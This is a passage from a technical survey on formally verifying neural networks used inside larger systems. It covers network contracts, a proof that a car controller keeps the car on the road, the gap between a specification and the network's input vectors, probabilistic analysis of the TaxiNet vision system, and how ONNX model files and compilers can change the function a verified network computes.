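If no f satisfies ψ, the claim "for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(f)" is true whatever Φ is. The hospital could prove that the concentration never exceeds 30, and also that it always does. If the contract is an axiom, as in Rocq, anyone can prove any statement, even one unrelated to f, as with the outputs 0.49 and 0.51. In Isabelle the contradiction stays inside the locale, but every theorem proved there is vacuous.

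The dosing project came close to this problem. Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, so the team had to adapt the contract. Simply replacing each "≤" with "<" would have made the contract impossible to meet, because at a concentration of exactly 30 the dose D would have had to be greater than 0 and also satisfy 30 + 0.0415 × D < 30. The file generated for Rocq has a separate rule for concentrations within 1 per cent of the limit, where the dose must be above 0 and below 0.001. A constant dose of 0.0005 meets this contract. But at exactly 30, any dose the rule allows takes the concentration slightly over the limit, by up to about 0.00004, so the axioms as printed do not quite give the inequality that the system proof needs.

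The surest way to show that a contract can be met is to produce a function that meets it. Daggitt and colleagues trained the dosing network partly for this purpose, and Marabou verified that it met the contract. A constant function can also show this without a verifier, although a contract that a constant can meet is probably weak. An impossible contract will eventually be discovered, because a sound verifier will reject every network. The risk of relying on one is greatest when a team proves the theorem about the system first and trains the network months later.

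Darvas and Müller proposed checking ordinary contracts one input at a time, but this is not enough when a contract compares several calls. For example, a contract might require that f(0) ≥ 1, that f(1) ≤ 0, and that f never decreases as its input grows. Each input has acceptable outputs on its own, but no function satisfies all three conditions. Other contracts can be met by some function but not by a ReLU network, such as "the output is at most 0 for negative x and at least 1 otherwise". A function that meets this contract must jump at 0, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function in real arithmetic.

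### What abstraction gains and loses

Daggitt and colleagues argue that writing realistic networks inside a proof assistant is impractical. The machine learning library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, and the earlier attempts they cite supported three. An abstract network needs none of these operators. It also saves repeated work, since each of Vehicle's four exports took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, and all four share the roughly 60,000 lines for training and verification. People also don't have to work out what the weights mean, which nobody can do for most networks.

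A proof cannot use anything the contract omits. Daggitt and colleagues accept this limitation, but they know of no practical case where a system proof depends on the network's internals. They suspect that a network with a meaningful internal structure could be split into parts, each with its own contract. Their view seems right for controllers like the car's, where one inequality about the output is enough.

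A missing fact can be hard to add to the contract when it involves two calls. Suppose a proof needs m(a, b) = m(b, a). With the small network written out in full, this takes a line of algebra. For inputs between 0 and 1 the network computes max(a − b, 0) + b, and swapping the inputs gives max(b − a, 0) + a. The two are equal because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z for every z. With an abstract m, the proof cannot use the property, even if it is true, until someone adds it to the contract and a verifier proves it. That can be hard even for small networks. When Alberti and colleagues asked whether two networks with five inputs always gave outputs within 0.125 of each other, every verifier they tried ran out of time.

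## Using the model's contract in a proof about a whole system

The car controller's contract is a single inequality, but it is enough to prove that the car stays on the road however long it drives. The proof also has to connect the program around the network, which works in metres, to the verifier, which works on the vectors the network receives. Daggitt and colleagues do this with three lemmas.

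Suppose a network f replaces a component h that a conventional program calls. The embedding e turns the program's data into a vector, and an "un-embedding" u turns the network's output into something the program can use, so the program computes u(f(e(x))). Let A be a contract in the program's own units and B a contract about vectors.

- System lemma: for every h, if h meets A, the system that uses h is safe.
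- Embedding lemma: for every g, if g meets B, then u(g(e(x))), as a function of x, meets A.
- Network lemma: f meets B.

Since f meets B, the embedding lemma shows that f, with e before it and u after it, meets A. The system lemma then shows that the system is safe. As before, a proof assistant suits the system lemma and a verifier suits the network lemma, but neither tool suits the embedding lemma well.

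### A car in a crosswind

The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. Its position is measured from the centre line, so the edges are at −3 and 3. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the sensor's position reading is wrong by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current and previous readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues adapted the problem from Boyer, Green and Moore, who had verified a hand-written controller.

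Let w be the wind speed, p the position, v the sideways velocity and r the reading. A prime marks the value one step later, d is the change in the wind, ε′ is the error of the new reading, and c is the controller:

w′ = w + d
p′ = p + v + w′
r′ = p′ + ε′
v′ = v + c(r′, r)

All four quantities start at 0. The contract A is:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Here x is the current reading and y the previous one. 2x − y equals x + (x − y), the current reading plus the distance the car has just moved, which is roughly where the car would be at the next step if it kept drifting at the same rate. The contract requires the controller's output, a change in velocity, to cancel that projected position to within 1.25. If the current reading is 2 and the previous one was 1.5, the projected position is 2.5, so the change in velocity must lie between −3.75 and −1.25.

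To prove that the car never leaves the road, we need a claim that holds at the start and that each step preserves. "The car is on the road" isn't enough, because a car at 2.9 that is moving outwards at 5 metres per step is on the road now but won't be at the next step. So let q = p + v + w, the next position if the wind stays the same. The claim is that |p| ≤ 3, |q| < 2, and the reading r is within 0.25 of p. It holds at the start, where everything is 0. If it holds now, it also holds one step later:

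1. The new position is p′ = q + d. Since |q| < 2 and |d| ≤ 1, |p′| < 3, so the car is still on the road.
2. Both positions are within 3 of the centre and both readings are within 0.25 of the positions, so both readings are within 3.25. The contract therefore applies.
3. The new projected position is q′ = p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (v + w′) + c(r′, r). The second motion equation gives v + w′ = p′ − p, so q′ = 2p′ − p + c(r′, r).
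4. Let ε be the error of the old reading. Replacing p′ by r′ − ε′ and p by r − ε gives q′ = (c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r) − 2ε′ + ε.
5. The part in brackets is smaller than 1.25 in size, 2ε′ is at most 0.5, and ε is at most 0.25. So |q′| < 2, and the claim holds again.

The bounds are 1.25 for the controller, 0.75 for the sensor and 1 for the wind. They add up to 3, exactly half the width of the road. The sensor bound counts the error of the current reading twice because the projection uses that reading twice.

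The proof has no margin. If the wind could change by 1.1 per step, the bound would be 3.1 and the proof would fail unless the contract's limit were lowered from 1.25 to 1.15. If the sensor error could reach 0.5, the limit would have to fall to 0.5, and the contract would have to cover readings up to 3.5. If the wind could change by 2.25 per step, the limit would have to be 0, and no function could satisfy the contract.

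The rule c(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies the contract without any network and would steer better than the contract requires. In the published paper, Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, chosen for its size. A real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles, and they hope designers can verify the safety requirement while training the network for the other goals.

The proof also depends on simplifications in the motion equations. Daggitt and colleagues noted in 2022 that the wind speed and the car's velocity can grow without limit. If the wind strengthens by 1 at every step, after 100 steps it blows at 100, and the claim about q requires the car's velocity to be between −105 and −95, which no car can achieve by steering. The system model also treats the car as a point, so a car whose centre is 2.9 metres from the centre line counts as on the road even though some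 of its wheels are not. Both problems are in the system lemma, so a better network would not fix them.

This approach has the advantage that the theorem covers any number of steps. Daggitt's 2026 talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, compares it with the dominant automated approach, in which a tool analyses the network and its surroundings together and computes where the system could be after n steps. Those tools need no human proof, but their guarantee ends at step n, and they slow down quickly as n grows. The proof about the car did need human work, because someone had to find both the contract and a property that each step preserves.

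### From metres to solver queries

The car's embedding, (x + 4)/8, maps the contract's limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres to 0.09375 and 0.90625. The network's output is already a change in velocity, so u leaves it unchanged.

Let x₀ and x₁ be the embedded current and previous readings, and let y be the network's output. The readings in metres are 8x₀ − 4 and 8x₁ − 4. The expression in the contract becomes

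y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4

A verifier looks for violations, so it needs this expression to be at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. That gives two queries, each with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75
−16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25

The contract uses "<", so its violations use "≤" and "≥", which avoids Marabou's trouble with strict inequalities. The second query has its signs reversed so that it also uses "≤". The system proof would also work with "at most 1.25", since the car may be at exactly 3.

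Together, the two queries express the contract B. Neither mentions a road, and a reader who saw only the number 2.75 could not easily tell whether it was right. Suppose a badly trained network returned 0 for the input (0.75, 0.6875). The left side of the second query would be −12 + 5.5 = −6.5, which is below −5.25, so this would be a counterexample. In metres, the readings are 2 now and 1.5 before, and an engineer can see at once that the car is drifting towards the edge while the controller does nothing. Vehicle converts counterexamples back in this way.

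The embedding lemma is easy to prove for the car because the conversion is simple arithmetic that can be undone, so A and B are the same condition in different units.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to prove the embedding lemma. Verifiers are not built for the discrete data and arbitrary computation that e and u may contain. In a proof assistant, the user would have to write out B and reason about it, and B may involve tens of thousands of inputs with no individual meaning. Without a tool that derives B from A, people write separate versions of the specification for training, the verifier and the system proof, and judge by eye whether they mean the same thing.

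The requirement is about physical objects, such as cars and road signs, but the network lemma is about vectors. Even a proved embedding lemma only partly connects the two, because A is also a statement about numbers. In the car proof, the connection to a real car comes from the assumption that every reading is within 0.25 of the true position. If ice on the sensor makes it read 1 metre off, all three lemmas are still true, but the car may leave the road.

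For images, even stating the requirement mathematically is hard. Take a black-and-white photograph of a stop sign, with the brightness of each pixel between 0 and 1. A robustness property requires the network to answer "stop sign" for every vector in D, the set of vectors whose entries each differ from the photograph's by at most 0.1. This property covers only the vectors in D, and doesn't guarantee that the network will recognize stop signs in general, or even one particular stop sign whenever it is photographed.

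D leaves out most pictures of stop signs. If the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, some pixels along the edges of the white letters change from nearly white to dark grey. These changes are far larger than 0.1, so the shifted picture is outside D. Photographs of the same sign taken at dusk or from across the road are also outside D.

D can also contain vectors that are not pictures of a stop sign. Suppose the photograph was taken in fog, with the sign's pixels all between 0.5 and 0.55 and the background at 0.45. The image with every pixel at 0.5 is a blank grey rectangle, but it is within 0.05 of the photograph, so it is in D and the property requires the network to call it a stop sign. If a pixel in the photograph has brightness 0.95, D also includes vectors with 1.05 there, which no image contains. Specification writers can exclude these out-of-range vectors with an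 extra condition, as a Vehicle specification printed by Cordeiro and colleagues does, but nobody knows how to write a condition that excludes every image without a sign.

The embedding lemma holds only if D contains the vector for every picture the system might meet, so the safety argument doesn't cover pictures missing from D. The extra vectors in D don't weaken the argument, but they make B harder to satisfy, so a verifier may reject a good network because of its answer on a grey rectangle.

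Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each image in the training data. Using more images makes the covered set larger, but a new photograph falls outside a region if even one of its thousands of pixels differs from the training image by more than 0.1. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method is hard to apply to vision and language.

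### Steps that come before the network

Even a perfect specification of images would have to account for what happens to a picture before f receives it. Resizing is an ordinary program, so it can be part of a proof. Suppose the system shrinks photographs by averaging blocks of four pixels. If each pixel of the original changes by at most 0.1, each average also changes by at most 0.1, so a robustness proof for the small image carries over to the large one. Bicubic resizing, which keeps edges sharper, can enlarge the change. In one common version, a new pixel halfway between two old ones in a row is a sum of four neighbours with weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the outer two fall by 0.1 and the inner two rise by 0.1, the result rises by 0.125. To guarantee robustness to changes of 0.1 in the original, the verifier has to prove it for changes of at least 0.125 in the resized row. The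 embedding lemma has to account for this increase, and without the lemma a correct proof about f can lead to a wrong conclusion about the system.

Replacing one resizing method with another can also change the input by more than the proof allows. Averaging a block of two black and two white pixels gives 0.5, but keeping only the top-left pixel gives 0 or 1. If a team verifies f on images resized by the first method and deploys it with the second, the proof may not cover the images f receives, even though the network is the same.

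A camera is harder to include because it is not a program. The same position on a road can produce many images, depending on light, weather and dirt on the lens, so the image is not a function of position.

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces and assigns each piece a whole number, and the network then looks up a vector for each number. Changing one letter can change how a word is cut, and so replace several vectors with entirely different ones. A small region around a sentence's vectors may therefore contain no other sentence, and a proof about that region would then cover no rewording. Two words that look identical on a screen may also have different numbers, if one contains a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a".

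Some requirements fail at this stage whatever the network does. If a tokenizer turns all text into lower case, "US" and "us" have the same number, so e gives the same vector for both. Because f is a function, it must then return the same output for both, and no network can satisfy A if A requires different answers. Similarly, if snow covers a line and the images from two different positions are identical, no network can steer differently at those positions.

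### Error rates in place of the network

When nobody can state the embedding lemma, one alternative is to measure how often the camera and network are wrong and build those error rates into the system model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle.

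Păsăreanu and colleagues had 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading. They sorted positions into five classes, from far left to far right, and headings into three, and then counted the network's answers. For headings, the counts give these rates:

| True heading | Images | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
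| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network chose the right class for 69.99 per cent of headings and 62.39 per cent of positions. The analysis replaces the camera and network with a random draw of an estimated position and heading at each step, according to these rates. The controller then chooses to go straight or turn, and the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities.

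Suppose the aircraft is on the far left and heading left. The network classifies a far-left position as central 38.2 per cent of the time, and a left heading as straight 4.3 per cent of the time. If both errors occur together, the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model multiplies the two rates, which gives a chance of about 1.6 per cent at that step. The program PRISM combines such steps and computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees, within a chosen number of steps. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second.

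This method works for a network of any size and needs no mathematical description of the camera. It also gives a useful answer for a network that is often wrong. A contract that required TaxiNet to choose the right class every time would be false, so the system lemma could not be applied. The result is a probability, not a guarantee for every input. It covers only a limited time, because a small chance of error that keeps recurring makes an eventual error almost certain. The method therefore has no useful counterpart to the theorem that the car never leaves the road.

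Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and accuracy on those rose to 76 per cent for headings and 65.78 per cent for positions. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each new image is an independent draw, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In thick fog, though, successive images will look much alike, so the real probability may be much higher.

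Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions do not change. To keep the model simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent. If one bad image tends to cause both errors, the 1.6 per cent above could be as high as 4.3 per cent.

The paper suggests that proofs about the network could rule out some errors completely, and states that the network does not mistake the left side of the taxiway for the right. Its own table, however, includes eight such mistakes, 4 among 2,693 images taken slightly left of the centre line and 4 among 3,304 taken slightly right. A proof that such mistakes never happen would also need a definition of every image the camera could take from the left side, which is the embedding gap again.

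Later work has loosened some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network judged headings correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming it starts on the line and facing straight ahead with probability at least 0.9. This probability was 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. With all the images pooled, as in the earlier work, it was 30.7 per cent, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. The error arises because the pooled model in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step.

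Watson and colleagues also give a rule for lighting that changes unpredictably. Suppose that, in every kind of lighting, any stretch of driving that starts with the aircraft meeting some requirement goes wrong with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends with the aircraft meeting the same requirement. Then k stretches in any order go wrong with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 3 per cent and ten stretches, the bound is about 26 per cent. As in the car proof, the argument depends on a requirement that each stretch preserves. But an expert has to list the kinds of lighting in advance and collect images for each, so the bound does not cover a condition missing from the list, such as rain on the lens.

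Measured rates are uncertain too. The network classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right headings, but that doesn't show it never will. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but only for up to four steps because the computation became too slow. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead includes the uncertainty in the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities.

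Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also use ranges. In their example, a car must brake for a stationary obstacle, and its detector is more reliable at some distances than at others. They divide the distance into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. For 95 per cent confidence across 20 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75 per cent. They then widen each interval, because the detection rate at one end of a bin may be lower than the bin's average. They prove that, at the chosen confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies within the range computed from the model.

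That proof assumes they have widened the intervals enough. They estimate how much the detection rate varies within a bin by fitting a smooth curve to the data, and the theorem holds only if the true variation is no larger than this estimate. In a simulation with known true rates, where the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the range contained the observed safety probability for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. They leave a theoretical study of the assumption to future work.

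## Which function a model file stands for

Error rates measured on a running network describe the program that was run, so measuring them doesn't require specifying which function it computes. A proof refers to a function f, whose meaning must be specified. When f is abstract, its contract specifies as much as the proof needs. To prove that a particular network satisfies the contract, a verifier must get the meaning of f from the model file.

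A model file describes a graph of operations, which determines a function only once someone has defined each operation and the numbers it works on. Constantinides (2019), in *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes the graph from the function and writes ⟦N⟧ for the function that a network N implements. In one example from the paper, the graph computes w₁x + w₂y and then applies ReLU to the result. With real numbers this graph gives max(w₁x + w₂y, 0), but with 4-bit numbers the same graph gives a different function.

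The ONNX specification defines a trained model in use as a stateless function that should give the same output whenever the input is the same, unless it draws random numbers. ONNX graphs have no cycles and no side effects. This is close to the definition of a pure function, but it doesn't determine which function a given file stands for.

### From training code to the running program

Suppose a team writes an image classifier in PyTorch, exports it to an ONNX file, runs a verifier on the file, and compiles the file for the chip in a camera. The team now has four versions of what it thinks of as one model (the code, the file, the verifier's internal copy and the compiled program), and each conversion between them can change the function.

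Exporters often work by tracing, which means running the code once on a sample input and recording the operations. *TorchLean* warns that tracing can miss branches in the code. For example, if the code brightens any picture whose average brightness is below 0.2, and the sample picture is bright, the exported file has no brightening step and processes dark pictures differently from the code.

Some layers also behave differently during training. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen values to zero while a network trains and does nothing afterwards. Exporting the model in training mode may put a random operation into the file, and random operations are the one exception to the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs.

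Layers with the same name can differ between libraries. Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, and padding adds empty cells at the edges so that the windows fit. As Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, explain, the "same" padding in the library Keras adds cells only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds equal numbers on opposite sides. Take a single row of three pixels, 1, 5 and 2, and windows two cells wide:

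- Keras adds one cell on the right. The windows are (1, 5) and (2, empty), and the output is 5, 2.
- PyTorch, with a padding of one, adds a cell at each end. The windows are (empty, 1) and (5, 2), the last cell is left over, and the output is 1, 5.

Both outputs contain two numbers, so comparing their sizes does not reveal the problem. An exact conversion must add a separate padding step before the pooling.

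Masks and layouts carry the same risk. A language model learns to predict the next word while a mask hides the later words. If a conversion loses the mask, the inputs and outputs keep their sizes, but the predictions now depend on those later words too. Layout is the order in which a program stores an array. A 2 × 2 image with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 if stored row by row and 1, 3, 2, 4 if stored column by column, so the same weights multiply different pixels.

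The verifier converts the file again, into its own representation. ONNX had 193 operators when Alberti and colleagues counted them, and their platform, CAISAR, supports a subset of version 13 of the operator set. Each ONNX file records the version it uses. If that version is newer, a team may have to convert the file before CAISAR can read it, which could also change the function. The file may not fix the weights either. If a weight also appears in the file's list of inputs, the stored value is only a default, and the ONNX specification lets a runtime accept another value from the caller.

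Finally, the compiler rearranges the operations to make them faster. In a small example from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, a compiler fuses two operations, so that

(0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2

The two sides are equal for real numbers, but a computer rounds at different points when calculating each. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers and ran them on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, using 100 test images for each combination. In all 18 combinations some scores changed, always by less than 0.000001, but no label changed.

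They then searched 100 of the most popular models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for inputs on which the two highest scores were almost equal. For 31 of the models, they found inputs whose label changed after compilation. Agreement on 100 sampled images was therefore poor evidence of agreement on all images, and a verified property is a claim about every input in D.

The implementation gap is the difference between the function the verifier analyses and the function the deployed program computes. It comes mainly from ordinary mistakes. *TorchLean* cites several surveys of bugs in deep learning software, which found that wrong shapes, padding, masks and training modes are common. These bugs are dangerous for verification because the converted model usually still runs, so a verifier can correctly prove a robustness property for a network with the wrong padding.

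Conversion can also need human judgement. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) moved two helicopter models from Keras to ONNX, then to C code, and finally to an embedded board. They had to alter the exported files before the code generators would accept them. One of the models estimates the aircraft's weight, and no generator they considered supported its main type of layer, so they rebuilt that model by hand in another tool.

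### What ONNX leaves undefined

Valot and colleagues divide the definition of a model into four levels. Each level adds detail to the one before:

- Level 0 gives mathematical formulas over real or whole numbers.
- Level 1 adds the number format, including what happens when a result doesn't fit. The 8-bit whole numbers end at 127, so 127 + 1 needs a rule.
- Level 2 adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exp.
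- Level 3 adds the way a compiler and a chip carry out each step, including any extra digits that the chip keeps for a while.

If two programs match at level 3, their outputs agree bit for bit. Valot and colleagues judge that ONNX "more or less" reaches level 0, although critical details are missing for some operators. ONNX doesn't reach level 1, because an ONNX file records the type of each number but not what happens on overflow.

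ONNX defines some of its operators exactly, as small graphs of other operators. But these graphs are ultimately built from primitive operators, which ONNX documents in prose. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the page on convolution, the basic operation of image networks, describes it in a single sentence, as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. Other pages refer the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details, so the operators' meaning depends partly on the libraries that ONNX is meant to move models between. A runtime may replace an operator's standard definition with its own faster code, and without an exact definition nobody can prove that the replacement is correct.

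For these reasons, Roy and colleagues could still write in May 2026 that ONNX had no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each file computes. The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group has been preparing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-related systems since 2024. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research agency CEA. Roy and colleagues noted that the group had announced no release date. Jenn presented the group's initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference.

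The group has since completed some of the definitions. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* reports two papers accepted for conferences in 2026. One defines individual operators both mathematically and as step-by-step programs, and proves that each program satisfies its mathematical definition. A tool then extracts C code from the programs. The other paper does the same for whole graphs. Its mathematical definition is nondeterministic, presumably because a graph often allows several orders of evaluation, and the group has proved that the accompanying implementation is deterministic and correct.

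The published code, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers only a subset of operators, such as addition and sigmoid, and one network, a logistic regression. The group wants other programmers to test their faster implementations against its verified one. Such tests could find many conversion errors but would not prove that none remain.

In 2023 Gauffriau and colleagues preferred the NNEF format to ONNX because NNEF's documentation defined almost every operation precisely. In 2025 Valot and colleagues, including Pagetti from the earlier team, chose ONNX because the popular training libraries support it. Verifiers also use ONNX.

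### A query language with a blank for the model format

Queries in VNN-LIB depend on ONNX, because a query states a property and the network is in a separate file. Roy and colleagues wanted to define the queries exactly without waiting for an exact definition of ONNX. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore leaves a blank, which they call a *network theory*. It lists the least that a model format has to define before a query about its models can mean anything:

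- its number types, and the set of values in each
- its arrays of numbers, called tensors, and its models
- the sizes and number types of each model's inputs and outputs
- the names of intermediate results inside a model
- when two models have the same structure
- the function that a model computes for each of its outputs
- comparison, addition, subtraction and multiplication of its numbers

Each version of ONNX can have its own theory. If a later version adds a number type, only the theory has to change, not the query language. This makes the gap in ONNX explicit but doesn't fill it. The Agda formalisation has the same gap, so it cannot establish that a verifier and a runtime compute a convolution the same way. The ONNX theory also requires a *function* for each output, so it assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

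Here is a query about the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs. The line that gives the language version is left out:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The verifier checks whether any input X, with both entries between 0 and 1, makes the output of f greater than 1. If none does, the output never exceeds 1 on that square. Because the type is "real", the verifier may treat the network's arithmetic as exact.

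As in Vehicle, the declaration fixes only the sizes and types of the inputs and outputs, and the user supplies the model file separately. Roy and colleagues also left out the names used in the file, so that a team doesn't have to rewrite its queries after re-exporting a model.

The choice can cause errors when a network has several inputs, because the verifier matches them to the file's inputs by order. Suppose the car controller took its current and previous readings as two separate inputs, and the file listed the previous one first. Both have the same type, so the verifier would accept the file and check the wrong function. For example, let the controller be c(x, y) = y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y the previous one. For a current reading of 2 and a previous one of 1.5, it returns −2.5, which the contract allows. With the readings swapped, it returns 2 − 3 = −1, which the contract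 forbids.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a query declare several networks and relate them. The clause "equal-to" means that two declarations stand for the same model file. A query needs it for two-run properties, which compare the outputs of two calls. To check that f never decreases as its first input grows, the query declares f and a copy, and is satisfiable if there are inputs X and Z, with X[0] ≤ Z[0] and X[1] = Z[1], such that f(X) > f(Z). The files must be identical, so two different files that compute the same function don't qualify.

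The clause "isomorphic-to" means that two models have the same graph structure but may have different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Their number types may also differ, so one model can be a compressed copy of the other. Both clauses let the verifier reuse results about one network when it checks the other.

Since a verdict depends on which theory is used, Roy and colleagues stress that people should record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every result, which they say people sometimes fail to do.

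### One graph with several readings

*TorchLean* instead defines the graph's operations inside Lean. Each operation has a tag, such as "linear" or "ReLU", and each tag has a definition in Lean. The definitions work for several kinds of number, so one graph G can be interpreted in several ways. The small network's interpretations in real and 32-bit numbers are the ones that disagreed at (1, −2^24). A third interpretation uses intervals, so each input is a range instead of a number. For inputs between 0 and 1, it gives the loose bound from earlier, an output of at most 2.

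Anyone stating a theorem about G has to specify which reading it concerns. The readings can give different numbers, but padding, masks and input order are the same in all of them because they are part of the graph. Array sizes are part of the types, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible sizes.

Fast programs for graphics processors remain outside Lean's logic. TorchLean links each such program to the operator that it is meant to compute and states the assumption that the two agree. The assumption comes with conditions on array sizes, number types, memory layout, rounding and the order of additions. If only tests support it, TorchLean keeps it on record as an assumption. A conclusion about the deployed model then needs two premises:

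1. The 32-bit reading of G has the property.
2. Every program that runs on the graphics processor agrees with its operator, under the stated conditions.

The second premise requires only approximate agreement. If the deployed output may differ from G's by up to 0.001, G must satisfy the property with a margin of at least 0.001.

This precision takes a lot of computing time. In one of the paper's examples, a stage of the search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with Lean's bit-level 32-bit arithmetic. On 30 robustness problems for a network that reads handwritten digits, the methods that Lean checked proved 6. An outside verifier found bounds for 13, but Lean would still have to check those bounds.

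The implementation gap also reappears for models imported from other tools. For those 30 problems, a Python script translated the ONNX files into a form Lean could read, and the checks ran in the computer's ordinary fast arithmetic, which Lean's logic cannot inspect. The approach works best for a model defined in TorchLean from the start.

### When the weights change

A team may close the gap on the day of the proof and then change the model. It may quantize the model (store its numbers in a smaller format to save memory and time) or fine-tune it (train it further on new data).

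Comparing the graphs doesn't show whether the proof still applies. Constantinides points out that quantizing a network keeps its graph but generally changes its function. Turning the quantized network into a digital circuit changes the graph, because many logic gates replace each operation, but the circuit computes exactly the same function.

The safest course is to verify the contract again for the new network, as after any retraining. The rest of the safety argument then carries over, unless the team has also changed the embedding, for example by scaling the inputs differently.

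Another option is to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. The car's contract requires |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25. Suppose the team proves the stricter bound 1.15 for the original network, and also proves that quantization changes the output by at most 0.1 for every permitted pair of readings. The quantized network then meets the original contract, since 1.15 + 0.1 = 1.25. The second claim can be written as an "isomorphic-to" query for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than 0.1. Such queries are hard to solve. As described earlier, every verifier that Alberti and colleagues tried on a question of this kind ran out of time. VNN-LIB 2.0 also forbids comparing numbers of different types, so a 32-bit output and an 8-bit output must first be converted to a common type.

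If a proved bound has no slack, a tiny change to the weights can make it false. In the small network, the output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ and never exceeds 1 on the unit square. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.01. The input (1, 0) then gives 1.01. The verifier can still reuse its bounds on h₁, h₂ and h₃, since they depend only on the earlier layer, which hasn't changed.

Small changes also add up. If each of five updates moves the output by at most 0.02, the last version may differ by as much as 0.1 from the one that the team verified.

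In aviation, Valot and colleagues apply the same argument with measurements. They start from the accuracy the designer requires and work out how far the deployed model may stray from the trained one. For the weight estimator, the largest permitted error was 1.0 and the trained model's largest error was 0.55, which leaves about 0.44 for the conversion. The strictest requirement left only 0.008. The 32-bit program on the embedded board stayed well inside this limit, as did a version with 16-bit integers, but a 12-bit version did not.

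This method saves the team from repeating every accuracy test on the board. But Valot and colleagues measured the differences on 4,288 test samples and left to future research a proof for other inputs. Their result supports claims about average accuracy better than it supports a contract that must hold for every input.

Vehicle's fingerprint of the model file, described earlier, detects new weights, but it can also change when the function stays the same, because exporting an unchanged model again may produce a different file. A new compiler or runtime may change the function without changing the fingerprint, so a record of what a team has verified needs to include the runtime, compiler and number format as well as the file.

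A customer who calls a model over the internet can't fingerprint its file. The provider can replace the weights and keep the model's name, so f may stand for different functions before and after the update. If the score for one refund request is 0.51 before the update and 0.49 after it, a proof that treats f as a single function contains the contradiction from earlier. Writing the score as f(v, x), where v is the version, removes the contradiction. The shop's proof that no customer gets both a refund and a rejection letter then holds only if both calls use the same v.

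Some proofs still hold if the model is updated in the middle of a run. The proof about the car applies the contract to one call at each step and never compares two calls, so the controller could change at every step, as long as each version meets the contract. A theorem of the form "for every f that meets the contract, the system is safe" doesn't guarantee this by itself, because it describes a system that uses one f throughout. Someone has to check whether the proof ever assumes that two calls at different times return the same output for the same input.

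## Real numbers in the proof, machine numbers in the model

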